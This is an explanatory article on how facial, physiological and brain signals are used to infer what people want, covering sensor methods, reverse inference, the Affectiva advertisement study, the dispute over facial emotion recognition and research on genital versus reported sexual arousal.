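# Physiological, facial and neural signals as evidence of what a person wants

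## The signals, and what it means to want something

The usual ways to find out what someone wants are to ask them and to watch what they choose. Another way is to record their face, eyes, heart, skin and brain activity with sensors, then use a statistical model called a decoder to estimate what they feel, like or will choose. In the 1960s, researchers measured people's pupils as they viewed advertisements, hoping to predict sales. Market researchers have since added brain scanners and software that codes facial expressions, and these methods have spread to robotics, medicine and the training of AI systems.

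The appeal lies in the known faults of self-report, meaning whatever a person says, rates or marks about their own state or wishes. People shade their answers to look good, or guess what the experimenter hopes to hear, and some people cannot answer at all. Bell, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of these methods in consumer research, argue that bodily measures can bring out attitudes that people are unable or unwilling to put into words. (A company founded by one of the co-authors helped to pay for the paper, though the review is frank about what can go wrong with each sensor.)

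### One viewer, one advertisement

Suppose a person in a laboratory watches a thirty-second advertisement for a chocolate bar. A researcher with a large budget could record many signals.

A camera and software can code visible facial expressions without the viewer knowing, if the light is good and the viewer faces the lens. Facial electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes to detect the electrical impulses of contracting muscles, chiefly the one that draws the brows into a frown and the one that lifts the cheeks into a smile. It responds within a fraction of a second and detects contractions too small to see. But it also picks up speech, fatigue and body movement, and Bell and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish a real smile from a fake one.

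An eye tracker uses infrared light reflected off the cornea to determine where the viewer is looking, up to 1,000 times a second. Gaze is a decent measure of visual attention, but it is also influenced by the size, colour and position of what's in view, and by the viewer's task. In one study in the same review, people searching a telephone directory noticed most of the large advertisements but only a quarter of the plain listings. A viewer can also attend to something without looking at it, which the tracker can't detect.

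The same device can measure the pupil, which ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres across. According to Mathôt (2018), in *Pupillometry*, the pupil begins to shrink about a fifth of a second after a light comes on. It widens after a sudden event, peaking half a second to a second later. Mental effort also widens it, and *Pupil size variations correlate with physical effort perception* reports the same effect for muscular effort. Light has by far the larger effect, so a cut from a dark kitchen to a sunny beach could hide any response to the chocolate. Mathôt considers attempts to tie dilation to one specific mental process "doomed to fail", because anything that activates the mind widens the pupil.

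To measure skin conductance, a researcher attaches electrodes to the palm and passes a small current between them. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, usually a second or more after the stimulus. Only the sympathetic nervous system, the branch that prepares the body for fight or flight, drives these sweat glands, so skin conductance is a cleaner measure of sympathetic activity than heart rate or pupil size. But room temperature, humidity, coffee, nicotine, medication, the time of day and recent exercise all shift it.

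Chest electrodes or a smartwatch can measure heart rate. A resting heart beats about once a second, so neither can give a new reading much more often than that. Excitement and physical effort speed the heart up, while something new or striking slows it for a few beats as the viewer takes notice. Age, fitness and medication complicate comparisons between people.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. It tracks changes within milliseconds but gives only a rough idea of where in the brain they arise. Surprise strongly affects the signal. One well-known wave, the P300, peaks about 300 milliseconds after an event, and in the original experiments it was larger when people could not predict whether they would see or hear something next. Blinking and jaw clenching also add voltages to the recording.

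Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to estimate brain activity. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres, even deep in the brain, but its time resolution is only about 2 to 5 seconds, so the responses to a joke and to the shot of the wrapper right after it may blur together. The viewer also has to lie still in a scanner, and small head movements spoil the images. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures the same kind of blood changes by shining light through the forehead, using a headband that a shopper could wear in a supermarket. It has the same lag as fMRI and reaches only the outer layer of the brain, and blood flow in the scalp interferes with the reading.

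### Arousal and valence

Psychologists sort much of what these sensors pick up along two dimensions. Arousal is how activated the body or mind is, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. A viewer who finds the chocolate advertisement hilarious and one who finds it revolting could have the same arousal but opposite valence. Arousal is also more than the strength of a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. *Read My Face*, a comparison of facial-coding software with bodily measures, treats the two dimensions as largely independent.

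The distinction matters because most of the convenient sensors track arousal. Skin conductance is one of these, and on its own it doesn't reliably separate delight from disgust. Pupil size also seems to track arousal. Early studies suggested that pupils widen at pleasant sights and narrow at unpleasant ones, which would have made pupil size a direct measure of liking. Later researchers matched pleasant and unpleasant pictures for arousal and found that both kinds widened the pupil more than neutral pictures did. Facial muscles give better evidence about valence. Sources disagree about heart rate. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* classes it with the valence measures, while *Technological advancements and opportunities in Neuromarketing* treats it as a measure of arousal and attention.

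Finer readings than these have less support. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites a meta-analysis that could not confirm that emotions such as fear, sadness and disgust each produce their own bodily pattern. Even on the two broad dimensions, bodily signals often don't match reported feelings. *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* (Cuve, Harper and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier experiments found little evidence that the two change together. The mismatch need not mean that either is wrong, but it does mean that one can't simply be substituted for the other.

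### Appeal, preference and endorsement

Even a perfect reading of arousal and valence would not establish what the viewer wants, partly because "want" can mean several things. The chocolate may look delicious while it is on the screen, which is momentary appeal. Offered the bar or an apple, the viewer may take the bar. That shows a preference, a ranking of options that appears in what a person chooses or says they would choose. But the viewer may also have resolved to eat less sugar, and may wish that advertisements like this one did not tempt them. The preference then lacks the viewer's endorsement, which means standing by a desire on reflection and wanting it to guide what happens.

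The standard illustration is the unwilling addict in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). The addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt calls this last want a second-order volition, a want about which of one's wants should move one to act. When the craving prevails anyway, the addict can meaningfully describe it as "a force other than his own", a line quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College. Frankfurt contrasts this addict with a wanton, who may feel the same conflict but has no preference about which side wins, as a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare explains.

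Nothing in Frankfurt's description implies that sensors would record different responses from the two addicts' palms or pupils when they see the drug. Both crave the drug and take it, so their choices may not differ either. The difference lies in the unwilling addict's attitude to the craving, which a researcher would ordinarily have to ask about.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doesn't accept that a desire becomes one's own through this kind of control from above. He replies that desires may be part of us because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires, whether or not we freely adopted them. On that view, a single moment of reflection might be a poor test, and a better one would look at how the desire fits with the rest of what the person does and cares about. Such a test requires more information about the person than Frankfurt's does, and thirty seconds of skin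 conductance data doesn't provide the information needed for either.

One of the studies in Bell and colleagues shows how easily different senses of "want" can be confused. Researchers had noticed that people rate environmentally friendly products highly but often don't buy them, so they scanned people's brains with fMRI while showing them advertising posters for green products and matched ordinary ones. Participants said they liked the green products more, but the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two brain areas that researchers associate with reward and personal value, responded more to the ordinary ones. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that scans can explain behaviour that self-reports get wrong, for instance because people want to seem virtuous. They may well be right, but the same data would also fit a person who is more drawn to the ordinary product and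 sincerely wants to be someone who buys the green one. The scan cannot distinguish this person from one who only wants to seem virtuous, so a marketer who treats the brain response as the real preference is assuming that what people really want is whatever appeals to them most.

So to infer an endorsed want from sensor data, one has to infer a state from the signal, a preference from the state, and endorsement from the preference. Evidence for one of these steps does not support the next.

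To infer a state from a signal, a researcher must show that the signal accompanies the state and, just as important, that it seldom occurs without it. Inferring a preference from that state requires a further link between the state and people's choices. Some studies find such a link. In a pair of studies on a skincare advertisement, an extra hand gesture by the model led people to choose the product more often and raised skin conductance, though viewers were unaware of any difference between the versions with and without it. This link does not always hold. Adding the word "new" to an advertisement made people look at it longer and slowed their hearts, but did not affect how much they reported liking it.

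Showing that a person endorses a preference takes another kind of evidence, such as what they say after thinking it over, or whether they take precautions against their own desire. Persistence is not enough. In another experiment in the review, people showed higher skin conductance for the cosmetic product they preferred, and both the preference and the response were still there a year later, but an addict's craving can last that long too. A strong or hard-to-fake response is not enough either, because a person can respond physically to something without endorsing a desire for it, as tests of sexual arousal show especially clearly.

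### Reasoning backwards from a signal

Most of the literature on inferring mental states from signals is about brain scans. Reverse inference starts from an observed signal and concludes that a particular mental state caused it, whereas an ordinary experiment puts people in a known state and measures what their brains do. The psychologist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), found reverse inference throughout the field, including in his own papers. The inference is deductively invalid. "Reward activates this region, and this region is active, so the person is experiencing reward" has the same form as "rain wets the street, and the street is wet, so it has rained." It would be valid only if nothing but reward activated the region.

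It can still count as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that a signal appears in 70% of the cases in which a person wants an item and in 30% of the cases in which they do not, and that the person wants 20% of the items on show. Then:

P(wanting | signal) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

If a person wants 200 of 1,000 items, and the signal appears for 140 of those and for 240 of the other 800, then it appears for 380 items in total. The person wants 140 of those 380, so the signal raises the probability that they want an item from 20% to about 37%. This is useful if one must bet, but the person still probably does not want the item.

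The result depends on the signal's selectivity and on the prior, the share of items that the person wanted to begin with. If the signal appeared in only 5% of the unwanted cases instead of 30%, the same calculation would give 78%. In an experiment where people want half the items, the original 70/30 signal points to a wanted item 70% of the time, so a sensor can do well in the laboratory and much worse in a shop where people want few of the items. Adding sensors helps, but less so when they share a weakness. A loud noise, for example, will probably both widen the pupil and dampen the palms, so measuring both adds little to measuring one.

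The 70/30 figures are invented, but the strength of evidence they imply is realistic. Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in Broca's area, which textbooks tie to language. The region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (about 19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (about 8%). If the odds that language is involved start out even, activity there raises the probability to only 0.69. The evidence multiplies the odds by 2.3, almost exactly as in the example above, and by a common convention anything below 3 counts as weak. His database used coarse categories and covered only part of the literature, so the exact number is not very reliable. He also found that smaller regions were more selective. Activity in the smallest one he tried multiplied the odds by 4.5.

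Five years later, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to *The New York Times* about an opinion piece by the marketing writer Martin Lindstrom, who had argued that activity in the insular cortex showed that people love their iPhones. They objected that activity in this region could reflect any of several processes, and that studies of decision making link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones. Brain scans attract this criticism because they seem to show mental states directly, but Poldrack explicitly says that the same limit applies to inferences from any observable data, which would include a smile, a fast heartbeat or a long look.

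### What the scores mean

Reports on decoders tend to summarise success in a single number, most often accuracy, the share of cases the decoder gets right. Accuracy means little unless the reader knows how often guessing would be right. With two equally common answers, a coin toss is right 50% of the time. If 80% of the items are unwanted, a program that always answers "unwanted" is right 80% of the time without using any of the signals.

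The AUC (area under the curve) guards against this trick. It is the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen wanted item higher than a randomly chosen unwanted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it does not measure how common wanted items are, so the arithmetic of the previous section still applies to a decoder with a good AUC.

When researchers predict a quantity, such as a rating from 1 to 10, they usually report a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no such relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter. A decoder's predictions, averaged across viewers for each of twenty advertisements, can correlate strongly with the average ratings even if the decoder predicts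 individual viewers' ratings very poorly.

Lee, Park and colleagues (*Emotional valence through pupil*, 2026) showed 40 students 50 grey pictures, half pleasant and half unpleasant, and trained classifiers to tell from the pupil alone which kind a student was viewing. With all the pictures pooled, the best accuracy was about 57%, with an AUC of 0.56. The reported error rates imply that pleasant pictures made up about 56% of the usable recordings, so always answering "pleasant" would have been nearly as accurate.

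The researchers then sorted the pictures by arousal and by fineness of visual detail, and trained a separate model on each group. In the best group, accuracy rose to 79% and AUC to 0.88. Lee and colleagues take this to show that the pupil does carry information about valence once one controls for the stronger influences. They may be right, but there are reasons to wait for a replication. They picked the best result from many combinations of picture group and model, and that group contained fewer than seven pictures. They tested each model on new students but not on new pictures, so the model could have learned how pupils react to those few images instead of how they react to pleasantness. Accuracy was misleading in another group, where a model scored 81% without recognising a single pleasant picture, because it nearly always answered "unpleasant" and most of the recordings were for unpleasant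 pictures. Its AUC was 0.45, a little worse than guessing.

All of these numbers compare the decoder's output with labels, ratings or behavior, which limits what a high score can establish. Lee and colleagues took their labels of pleasant and unpleasant from Shutterstock, which sold them the pictures, rather than from the students. If a student loathed a picture that Shutterstock had labeled positive, and the decoder detected this correctly, its answer would count as an error. The students' own ratings would have been closer to the target, but a decoder trained on self-reports learns to predict those reports, including any faults in them. Button presses and purchases record preference but not the reasons for it.

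Advertisers like sales figures because they don't depend on asking people questions. In one study that Bell and colleagues describe, researchers recorded eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, EEG, fMRI and self-reports from people watching advertisements, and compared all of these with how the market had responded. Self-reports were the strongest predictor, though activity in the ventral striatum improved the forecast further. Market response is a sensible measure for a company choosing which advertisement to run, but as evidence of what people want it has the drawback of counting an unwilling addict's purchases the same as everyone else's.

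## Facial-expression software that rates advertisements

Advertisers can ask viewers whether they enjoyed a commercial, or they can hire a facial-coding company. These companies film viewers at home through their own webcams and use software to estimate from their expressions how much they liked the commercial. McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015) tested this method on a large scale in *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, using software from Affectiva, a company two of them had co-founded. Mars, which makes chocolate bars and pet food, helped pay for the work.

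### From a webcam to a rating

The software's categories for facial movement come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. They divided visible facial movement into "action units", each corresponding to one muscle or a few that move together. Unit 1 raises the inner ends of the eyebrows, unit 4 lowers the brows, and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth, as in a smile. The codes describe only movement, so a coder marks unit 4 for a lowered brow whether the person is angry, puzzled or squinting at the sun. Coders need weeks of training, and a minute of video can take them five or six hours, so there was an obvious reason to automate the job.

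Affectiva's program first looks for a face in each frame of the webcam video and tracks 22 points on it, such as the corners of the mouth. It then summarises the pattern of light and dark edges across the face and passes the summary to classifiers that the company trained on more than 5,000 images labelled by human coders. One classifier gives the probability that the face is smiling, and others do the same for raised eyebrows and for an expression of disgust.

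Another classifier scores valence from −1 to 1. In its training images, any smile counted as +1. A face without a smile counted as −1 if it had lowered brows, a wrinkled nose or a downturned mouth, and as 0 otherwise. Nobody had checked how pleasant the people in the images felt, so "valence" here refers only to certain facial movements, and a viewer who frowns in concentration will tend to get a negative score.

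The classifiers were much better at detecting smiles than displeasure. Against the human coders' labels, the smile detector had an AUC of 0.97, while the valence classifier had an AUC of 0.72 for telling negative faces from neutral ones. Image quality also makes a large difference. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces and emotion, the best programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest with everyday photographs, accuracy fell below 83%. Even that figure overstates how well the programs did, because any one facial movement is absent from most faces, so a program can often be right by reporting no movement. A stricter measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed movements and false alarms, was below 0.65.

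The last step uses viewers' expressions to predict how highly people rate a commercial. For each moment of the commercial, the researchers average each of the four expression scores across everyone who watched it. They take the mean, minimum, maximum and overall slope of each averaged curve, which gives 16 numbers per commercial. A second model learns which combinations of these numbers go with highly rated commercials.

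### What the Affectiva study found

McDuff and colleagues recruited 1,223 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each person watched ten commercials out of a pool of 170, mostly for sweets, pet food and instant rice or pasta, so each commercial had about 72 viewers. (Most people who started the survey never got that far. About half had no working webcam, and about half of the rest did not want anyone to film them.)

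After each commercial, viewers rated how much they had liked it on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated how likely they were to buy each brand the next time they shopped, once about three days before the session and once after all ten commercials. The researchers used the change between those two ratings to measure purchase intent. Both measures therefore rely on self-reports, although the researchers present the method as a way to avoid them.

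The researchers averaged the answers for each commercial and split the commercials at the median. The model had to tell the upper half from the lower half. They trained it on every commercial but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each commercial.

| Commercials | What the model used | AUC, liking | AUC, change in purchase intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Faces | 0.78 | 0.76 |
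| All | Faces, country and product type | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Amusing ones only | Faces | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Amusing ones only | Faces, country and product type | 0.85 | 0.78 |

McDuff and colleagues report 0.85 for liking and 0.78 for purchase intent in their abstract. Both numbers come from the bottom row, so they apply to fewer than half of the commercials and to a model that also used the country and product type. A reader could easily mistake them for results from faces alone across all 170 commercials. The fairer figures for faces alone are 0.78 and 0.76, which are still well above chance. With country and product type added, and at the best-performing cut-off, the model put 125 of 165 commercials (76%) in the correct half for liking.

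The researchers conclude that liking was easier to predict than purchase intent, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Across all the commercials, predictions from faces alone scored almost the same for both. Adding country and product type slightly lowered the score for intent across all commercials but raised it a lot for the amusing ones, which looks more like noise than a real effect. That comparison included only 74 amusing commercials, so the margin of error on an AUC of 0.78, by a standard formula, is about 0.1 in either direction.

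A stricter test gives better evidence for a gap. Each person watched ten commercials, so the same people's faces had appeared in both the training data and the test data. When the researchers removed this overlap by leaving out ten commercials at a time, the AUC was 0.82 for liking and 0.68 for purchase intent.

This gap makes sense because the smile and the liking score are reactions to the same half-minute of video, given one just after the other. Purchase intent is about the brand, so it also depends on price, habit and what the viewer already has at home. The change in purchase intent is also the difference between two answers given days apart, so it contains the errors of both. Across the commercials, its correlation with liking was only 0.07, so even perfectly identifying the best-liked commercials would give almost no information about which ones made people more inclined to buy.

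McDuff and colleagues suggest that a smile helps a brand mainly when the brand has just appeared on screen. Among the examples they plotted, smiles followed the brand's appearance in every commercial that had raised purchase intent and in none of the failures that the model had correctly identified. The idea is plausible and fits an earlier study of smiles and advertising, but they drew it from a handful of cases after the fact, and the model's inputs did not include the timing of the brand. People also do not always buy what they say they intend to buy, and attempts to link webcam reactions to sales have had mixed results.

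### The group and the single viewer

All of these scores are for commercials, so they do not show how well the software can judge one person. The raw recordings suggest that it would often have no expressions to analyze. It detected no expression in 83% of the frames in which it found a face, and none throughout 45% of the recordings. Yet every commercial drew a clear expression from at least one viewer.

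The method works because it averages many viewers' responses. The effect of random differences between viewers shrinks with the square root of their number, so averaging 72 people reduces it by a factor of about eight. A small tendency for good commercials to produce more smiles can then be detected, even if most viewers sit still. A person who watches without expression and then gives the commercial five out of five has little effect on the average, but software that had to rate this person's enjoyment would get it wrong.

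Some of the same researchers had already tried to classify individual reactions in *Predicting Online Media Effectiveness Based on Smile Responses Gathered Over the Internet*, by McDuff, Demirdjian and colleagues. They used more than 1,500 recordings to sort viewers by whether they liked a clip and wanted to see it again. They called the problem very challenging, partly because people differ so much in how they react.

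So a company choosing between two commercials can make good use of the group result. The result gives much weaker support for adapting a streaming service to one viewer's facial expressions, or for monitoring one employee's or student's mood. The EU has largely banned emotion recognition at work and in education.

### Whether a face shows an emotion

The software can predict ratings using only a correlation between expressions and ratings, but companies have often claimed more than that. Barrett and colleagues list Affectiva and Microsoft among the firms that say they can detect emotions. Microsoft advertised a service for recognising anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in anyone's face, whatever their culture. Claims like this rely on the reverse inference that Poldrack criticised in brain imaging, such as concluding from a scowl that a person is angry.

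The review sets out four conditions for such an inference. Applied to anger, reliability means that angry people usually scowl, and specificity means that people rarely scowl when they are not angry. Generalisability means that both hold outside the laboratory and in other cultures. Validity means that the people the researchers counted as angry really were angry.

The review's evidence on reliability comes from a meta-analysis of 47 studies with about 3,600 participants. For the six emotions that most research covers (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, put the figure for scowling in anger at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), and a later paper she co-wrote puts it at about 30%. Under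 the review's criteria, a rate below 40% is weak evidence and a rate of at least 70% is strong evidence. These thresholds are adapted from a 1999 paper co-written by Dacher Keltner, who is now one of the review's main opponents.

Specificity is harder to judge because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without its emotion. The cases researchers have examined are not encouraging. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave a smile that wrinkled the outer corners of the eyes, which has long been taken as the mark of genuine happiness. Whether the winners were interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than how happy they said they were.

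On generalisability, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a small, remote society. Researchers have more often shown photographs of faces to people in such societies and asked what the expressions mean. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed gasp, the textbook expression of fear, as a threat.

Validity may be the most fundamental problem, since no known bodily measure establishes whether a person is angry. Researchers have to rely on what participants report, what onlookers judge or their own sense of what a situation would make people feel, so a finding that a face "accurately" shows an emotion means that two judgements agree. In one early experiment, researchers gave babies a biscuit, took it away and interpreted the scowls that followed as anger. Some of them later decided that the scowls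 were signs of distress more generally.

In their review, Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry some information, since people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. They object to treating a smile or a scowl as a diagnosis of what the person feels.

### What actors do

Actors are a useful test of the textbook faces because they try to show emotions that other people may hide. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied 604 photographs of 155 actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given the actors short scenes to play, such as a biker who leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers asked 839 people, who were not shown the photographs, to rate which of 13 emotions each scene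 would evoke. Three trained coders separately recorded the actors' facial movements by hand, because the team had found that software got some of the action units consistently wrong.

When the scene called for anger, the actors scowled about 30% of the time. Half of all the scowls in the collection came from scenes that did not call for anger. The expected faces for fear, happiness and surprise did somewhat better but fell well short of the 70% standard.

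Le Mau and colleagues consider this too unreliable for telling whether someone is angry. That seems right, but a scowl was still some evidence of anger in their data. Anger scenes made up 128 of the 604, or 21%, and seeing a scowl raised the probability of anger to about 50%, so scowls were roughly 3.7 times as common in anger scenes as in the others (about 30% against 8%). Where anger is rarer, a scowling person is less likely to be angry. If only 5% of the people in front of a camera were angry, a scowl would raise the probability to about 16%.

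The photographs are also limited because a still image loses the timing of an expression, all the actors worked in English-speaking North America, and many of the scenes evoked more than one emotion. The mixed emotions matter most for the theory. When the researchers kept only the most intense scenes, the average share of expected faces that appeared with the wrong emotion rose from 58% to 77%, but raters had also found these scenes the most mixed. A defender of the textbook faces could fairly object that a scene evoking anger, fear and shame together is a poor test of the face for anger, though Le Mau and colleagues would answer that emotions are usually mixed in real life.

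Other people also judged the photographs, either alone or together with the written scene. Judgements of the face and scene together had a typical correlation of 0.84 with judgements of the scene alone, but only 0.66 with judgements of the face alone. So people who had both relied more on the scene than on the face.

### The case for more than six emotions

Keltner, Alan Cowen and their colleagues think that Barrett's side has shown the weakness of one theory, which holds that there are six emotions, each with a fixed facial expression. *Mapping the Passions* (2019), by Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, replied to the review in the same journal and proposed a much larger map of emotional experience and expression. A later summary, *Semantic Space Theory* (2023), by Keltner, Brooks and Cowen, describes more than 20 kinds of emotion that blend into one another. On this view, sorting faces into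 six categories predicts little because it discards most of what the faces convey.

The largest test of this idea for faces is in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). About 1,300 English-language participants, mostly in North America and Europe, and 61 people in Japan filmed themselves watching short videos of subjects such as births, accidents, landscapes and practical jokes. The study used 2,185 videos and collected 45,231 recorded reactions. After each video, participants chose from 34 emotions to describe how they had felt. Human raters and a neural network described the expressions, and the researchers then tried to predict the reported feelings from those descriptions.

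The method predicted viewers' average feelings well, with correlations between predicted and reported feelings of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The researchers could distinguish at least 12 kinds of experience from the face, considerably more than a smile detector can. This is good evidence that expressions reflect more than whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

For individuals, Cowen and colleagues themselves call the predictions only modestly accurate. One American's reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in the average expression across videos, and one Japanese participant's captured 3.1%. So the study has the same gap between the group and the single viewer as the advertising study, even with a far richer set of emotions. It also had an advantage that an advertiser would lack. After people in a pilot said that they had been holding back, the researchers told participants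 to use their faces expressively and to react so that others could understand their feelings. Some of what the model picked up was therefore deliberate communication, and people watching television alone may show much less. (Several of the researchers, including Cowen, work for the company Hume AI, which has a commercial interest in reading emotions.)

The two camps also disagree about how many emotions the data contain. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025), a methods paper, compares earlier work by Cowen and Keltner with a study by some of the paper's own authors, and argues that different statistical choices can produce very different numbers of dimensions. It also reports Barrett's suspicion that Cowen and Keltner's method favours the categories they started with. If people can answer only by choosing among 34 emotion words, the analysis may partly reproduce that list. This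 would not explain away the successful predictions from faces, but it does make a count of "12" or "21" less certain than it appears.

### How to read a score for emotion recognition

The score of any system that claims to recognise emotions depends heavily on how the correct answers were decided. If actors posed for the faces, the correct answer is the emotion they meant to portray. Scores on simple posed expressions are likely to be too optimistic, because Barrett and colleagues found that people asked to pose an emotion come closer to the textbook face than people who are feeling it. If outside raters labelled the faces, a system can score highly by reproducing their mistakes. The person's own report is imperfect, but it is closest to what the system claims to measure. Cowen and colleagues had only modest success with individuals when their results were judged against such reports.

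This applies even more to multimodal AI models, which can process images, sound and text together. Their input can include the biker, the Porsche and the dented Harley as well as the scowl. Since human raters rely heavily on the situation, a model could match their ratings closely without being any better at reading faces. That may be useful, but it would be wrong to credit the face with information that came from the scene. A fair comparison would test the same model on the face alone, on the scene alone and on both together, as Le Mau and colleagues did with people.

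### What a smile can predict

The advertising result is consistent with both positions in this dispute. Barrett argues that context gives a facial movement its meaning, and an advertising test keeps the context almost constant. Everyone watches the same short film, knows that it is a commercial and rates it moments later. The film is usually meant to please. In those conditions, more smiling goes with higher ratings, whether the smiles express amusement, politeness or relief. For Cowen and Keltner, smiles are only part of the available information, so software that could distinguish amusement from affection or awe should predict ratings even better.

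Under either account, the software's model of smiles needs to be tested again before it is used in a different setting. McDuff and colleagues note that the relationship between facial expressions and an advertisement's success would probably be different for a charity appeal, which aims at sympathy, than for a comic commercial. A model trained on chocolate commercials might give a charity appeal a low rating because it had moved people.

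A smile is even weaker evidence of what a viewer wants. A viewer may laugh throughout a chocolate commercial and rate it five out of five but feel no more inclined to buy the chocolate, which is consistent with the near-zero correlation between liking and purchase intent. A viewer who does become more inclined to buy it may still have resolved to eat less sugar. The survey had no question about such resolutions, so a model trained on its answers could not have learned to detect them.

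## Sexual arousal tests, where body and words often disagree

Genital responses are much harder to control than a smile, which a viewer can suppress or fake, so people have often taken them as more reliable evidence of desire than anything a person says. Researchers have compared genital responses with self-reports since the late 1960s, and this is probably the best-measured case of a bodily response that differs from what people report.

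### What the instruments record

Genital plethysmography measures changes in blood flow to the genitals. For men, the usual device is a gauge around the penis that records changes in circumference, though some laboratories use a sealed cylinder that records changes in volume. For women, researchers usually use a vaginal photoplethysmograph, an acrylic probe the size of a tampon that shines light on the vaginal wall and measures how much is reflected, which changes as the tissue fills with blood. Some researchers instead clip a temperature sensor to the labia, because extra blood warms the skin.

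The vaginal probe has limits even as a measure of blood flow. Its output is a voltage that doesn't correspond to any clear physical quantity, so a higher reading for one woman than for another may not mean she had a stronger response. One component of the signal, which tracks slow changes in blood volume, also seems to rise when a woman is anxious. Most researchers instead report the change with each heartbeat, which appears to respond only to sexual material.

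In *Desynchrony Between Subjective and Genital Sexual Arousal in Women*, Meston and Stanton (2018) describe the usual experiment. A woman watches a neutral film, such as a nature documentary, then an erotic one, and afterwards rates how sexually aroused she felt. The researchers average the recording from the probe and calculate how well it matches the ratings, which they call concordance.

### How closely the two agree

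*Agreement of self-reported and genital measures of sexual arousal* (Chivers, Seto and colleagues, 2010) pooled 132 studies from 1969 to 2007, with 2,505 women and 1,918 men. The average correlation between genital response and reported sexual arousal was 0.26 for women and 0.66 for men.

These correlations measure how closely genital response and reported arousal vary together, not how often they agree. Press accounts have misread them as percentages, as if a woman's body and her words agreed 26% of the time. The squares of the correlations, about 7% for women and 44% for men, are not rates of agreement either. A low correlation need not mean that the measures conflict. If a woman had a strong genital response and reported strong sexual arousal throughout a film, the two measures would agree completely, but there would be no correlation because neither varied.

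The averages also depend on how researchers run the experiment. In the table, every row after the first covers only healthy volunteers who saw, read or heard sexual material under ordinary laboratory conditions.

| Studies | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Ratings given after the material | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Ratings given during the material | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| One kind of sexual material | 0.26 | 0.62 |
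| Several kinds of sexual material | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Correlation across different people | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Correlation within one person | 0.43 | 0.91 |

Chivers and colleagues had expected women's ratings to match their genital responses more closely when given during the film, before memory or second thoughts could interfere. The timing made no difference for women. For men, the correlation fell to 0.44 with ratings given during the film, and the gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant, though only three studies of men were included. The men's correlation may have fallen because rating disturbs the response itself. In an earlier experiment, men who had to move a lever while watching had weaker erections, perhaps because the task distracted them.

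Showing women several kinds of material nearly doubled the correlation. That makes sense because both measures then have more room to vary, but again there were only four such studies. The last two rows of the table distinguish correlations across people from correlations within one person. A correlation across people tests whether those with the largest readings also report the most sexual arousal, which is a poor test if readings from different people aren't comparable. The correlation within one person, which was higher for both sexes, tests whether that person's readings and ratings rise and fall together.

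The instrument seems to matter too. Women's average correlation was 0.55 with temperature sensors and 0.27 with the usual vaginal signal, perhaps because women find it easier to notice warmth on the outside of the body than blood flow inside it. In the three studies that used temperature for both sexes, the correlations were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.63 for women and 0.71, 0.73 and 0.31 for men. These studies found little difference between the sexes, but they were tiny. In the 13 studies that tested both sexes under similar conditions, mostly with the standard devices, the averages were 0.44 for women and 0.66 for men. The sexes probably do differ, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

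Films made for women produced about the same agreement between women's reported arousal and their bodily responses as commercial pornography made for men (0.29 against 0.27). This is evidence against the popular explanation that women report little arousal because they dislike pornography made for men, even while their bodies respond to it.

Later work has paid more attention to differences among women. When women rate their arousal continuously during a film, researchers can compare each woman's ratings with her genital response over time. Meston and Stanton report that the two rise and fall together almost exactly in some women but are unrelated in others. The strength of a woman's physical response did not predict which group she was in. Women who were more attentive to sensations inside their bodies had higher concordance. Meston and Stanton see no reason to treat low concordance as a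 disorder, since a woman may care more about her partner or the setting than about her genital response.

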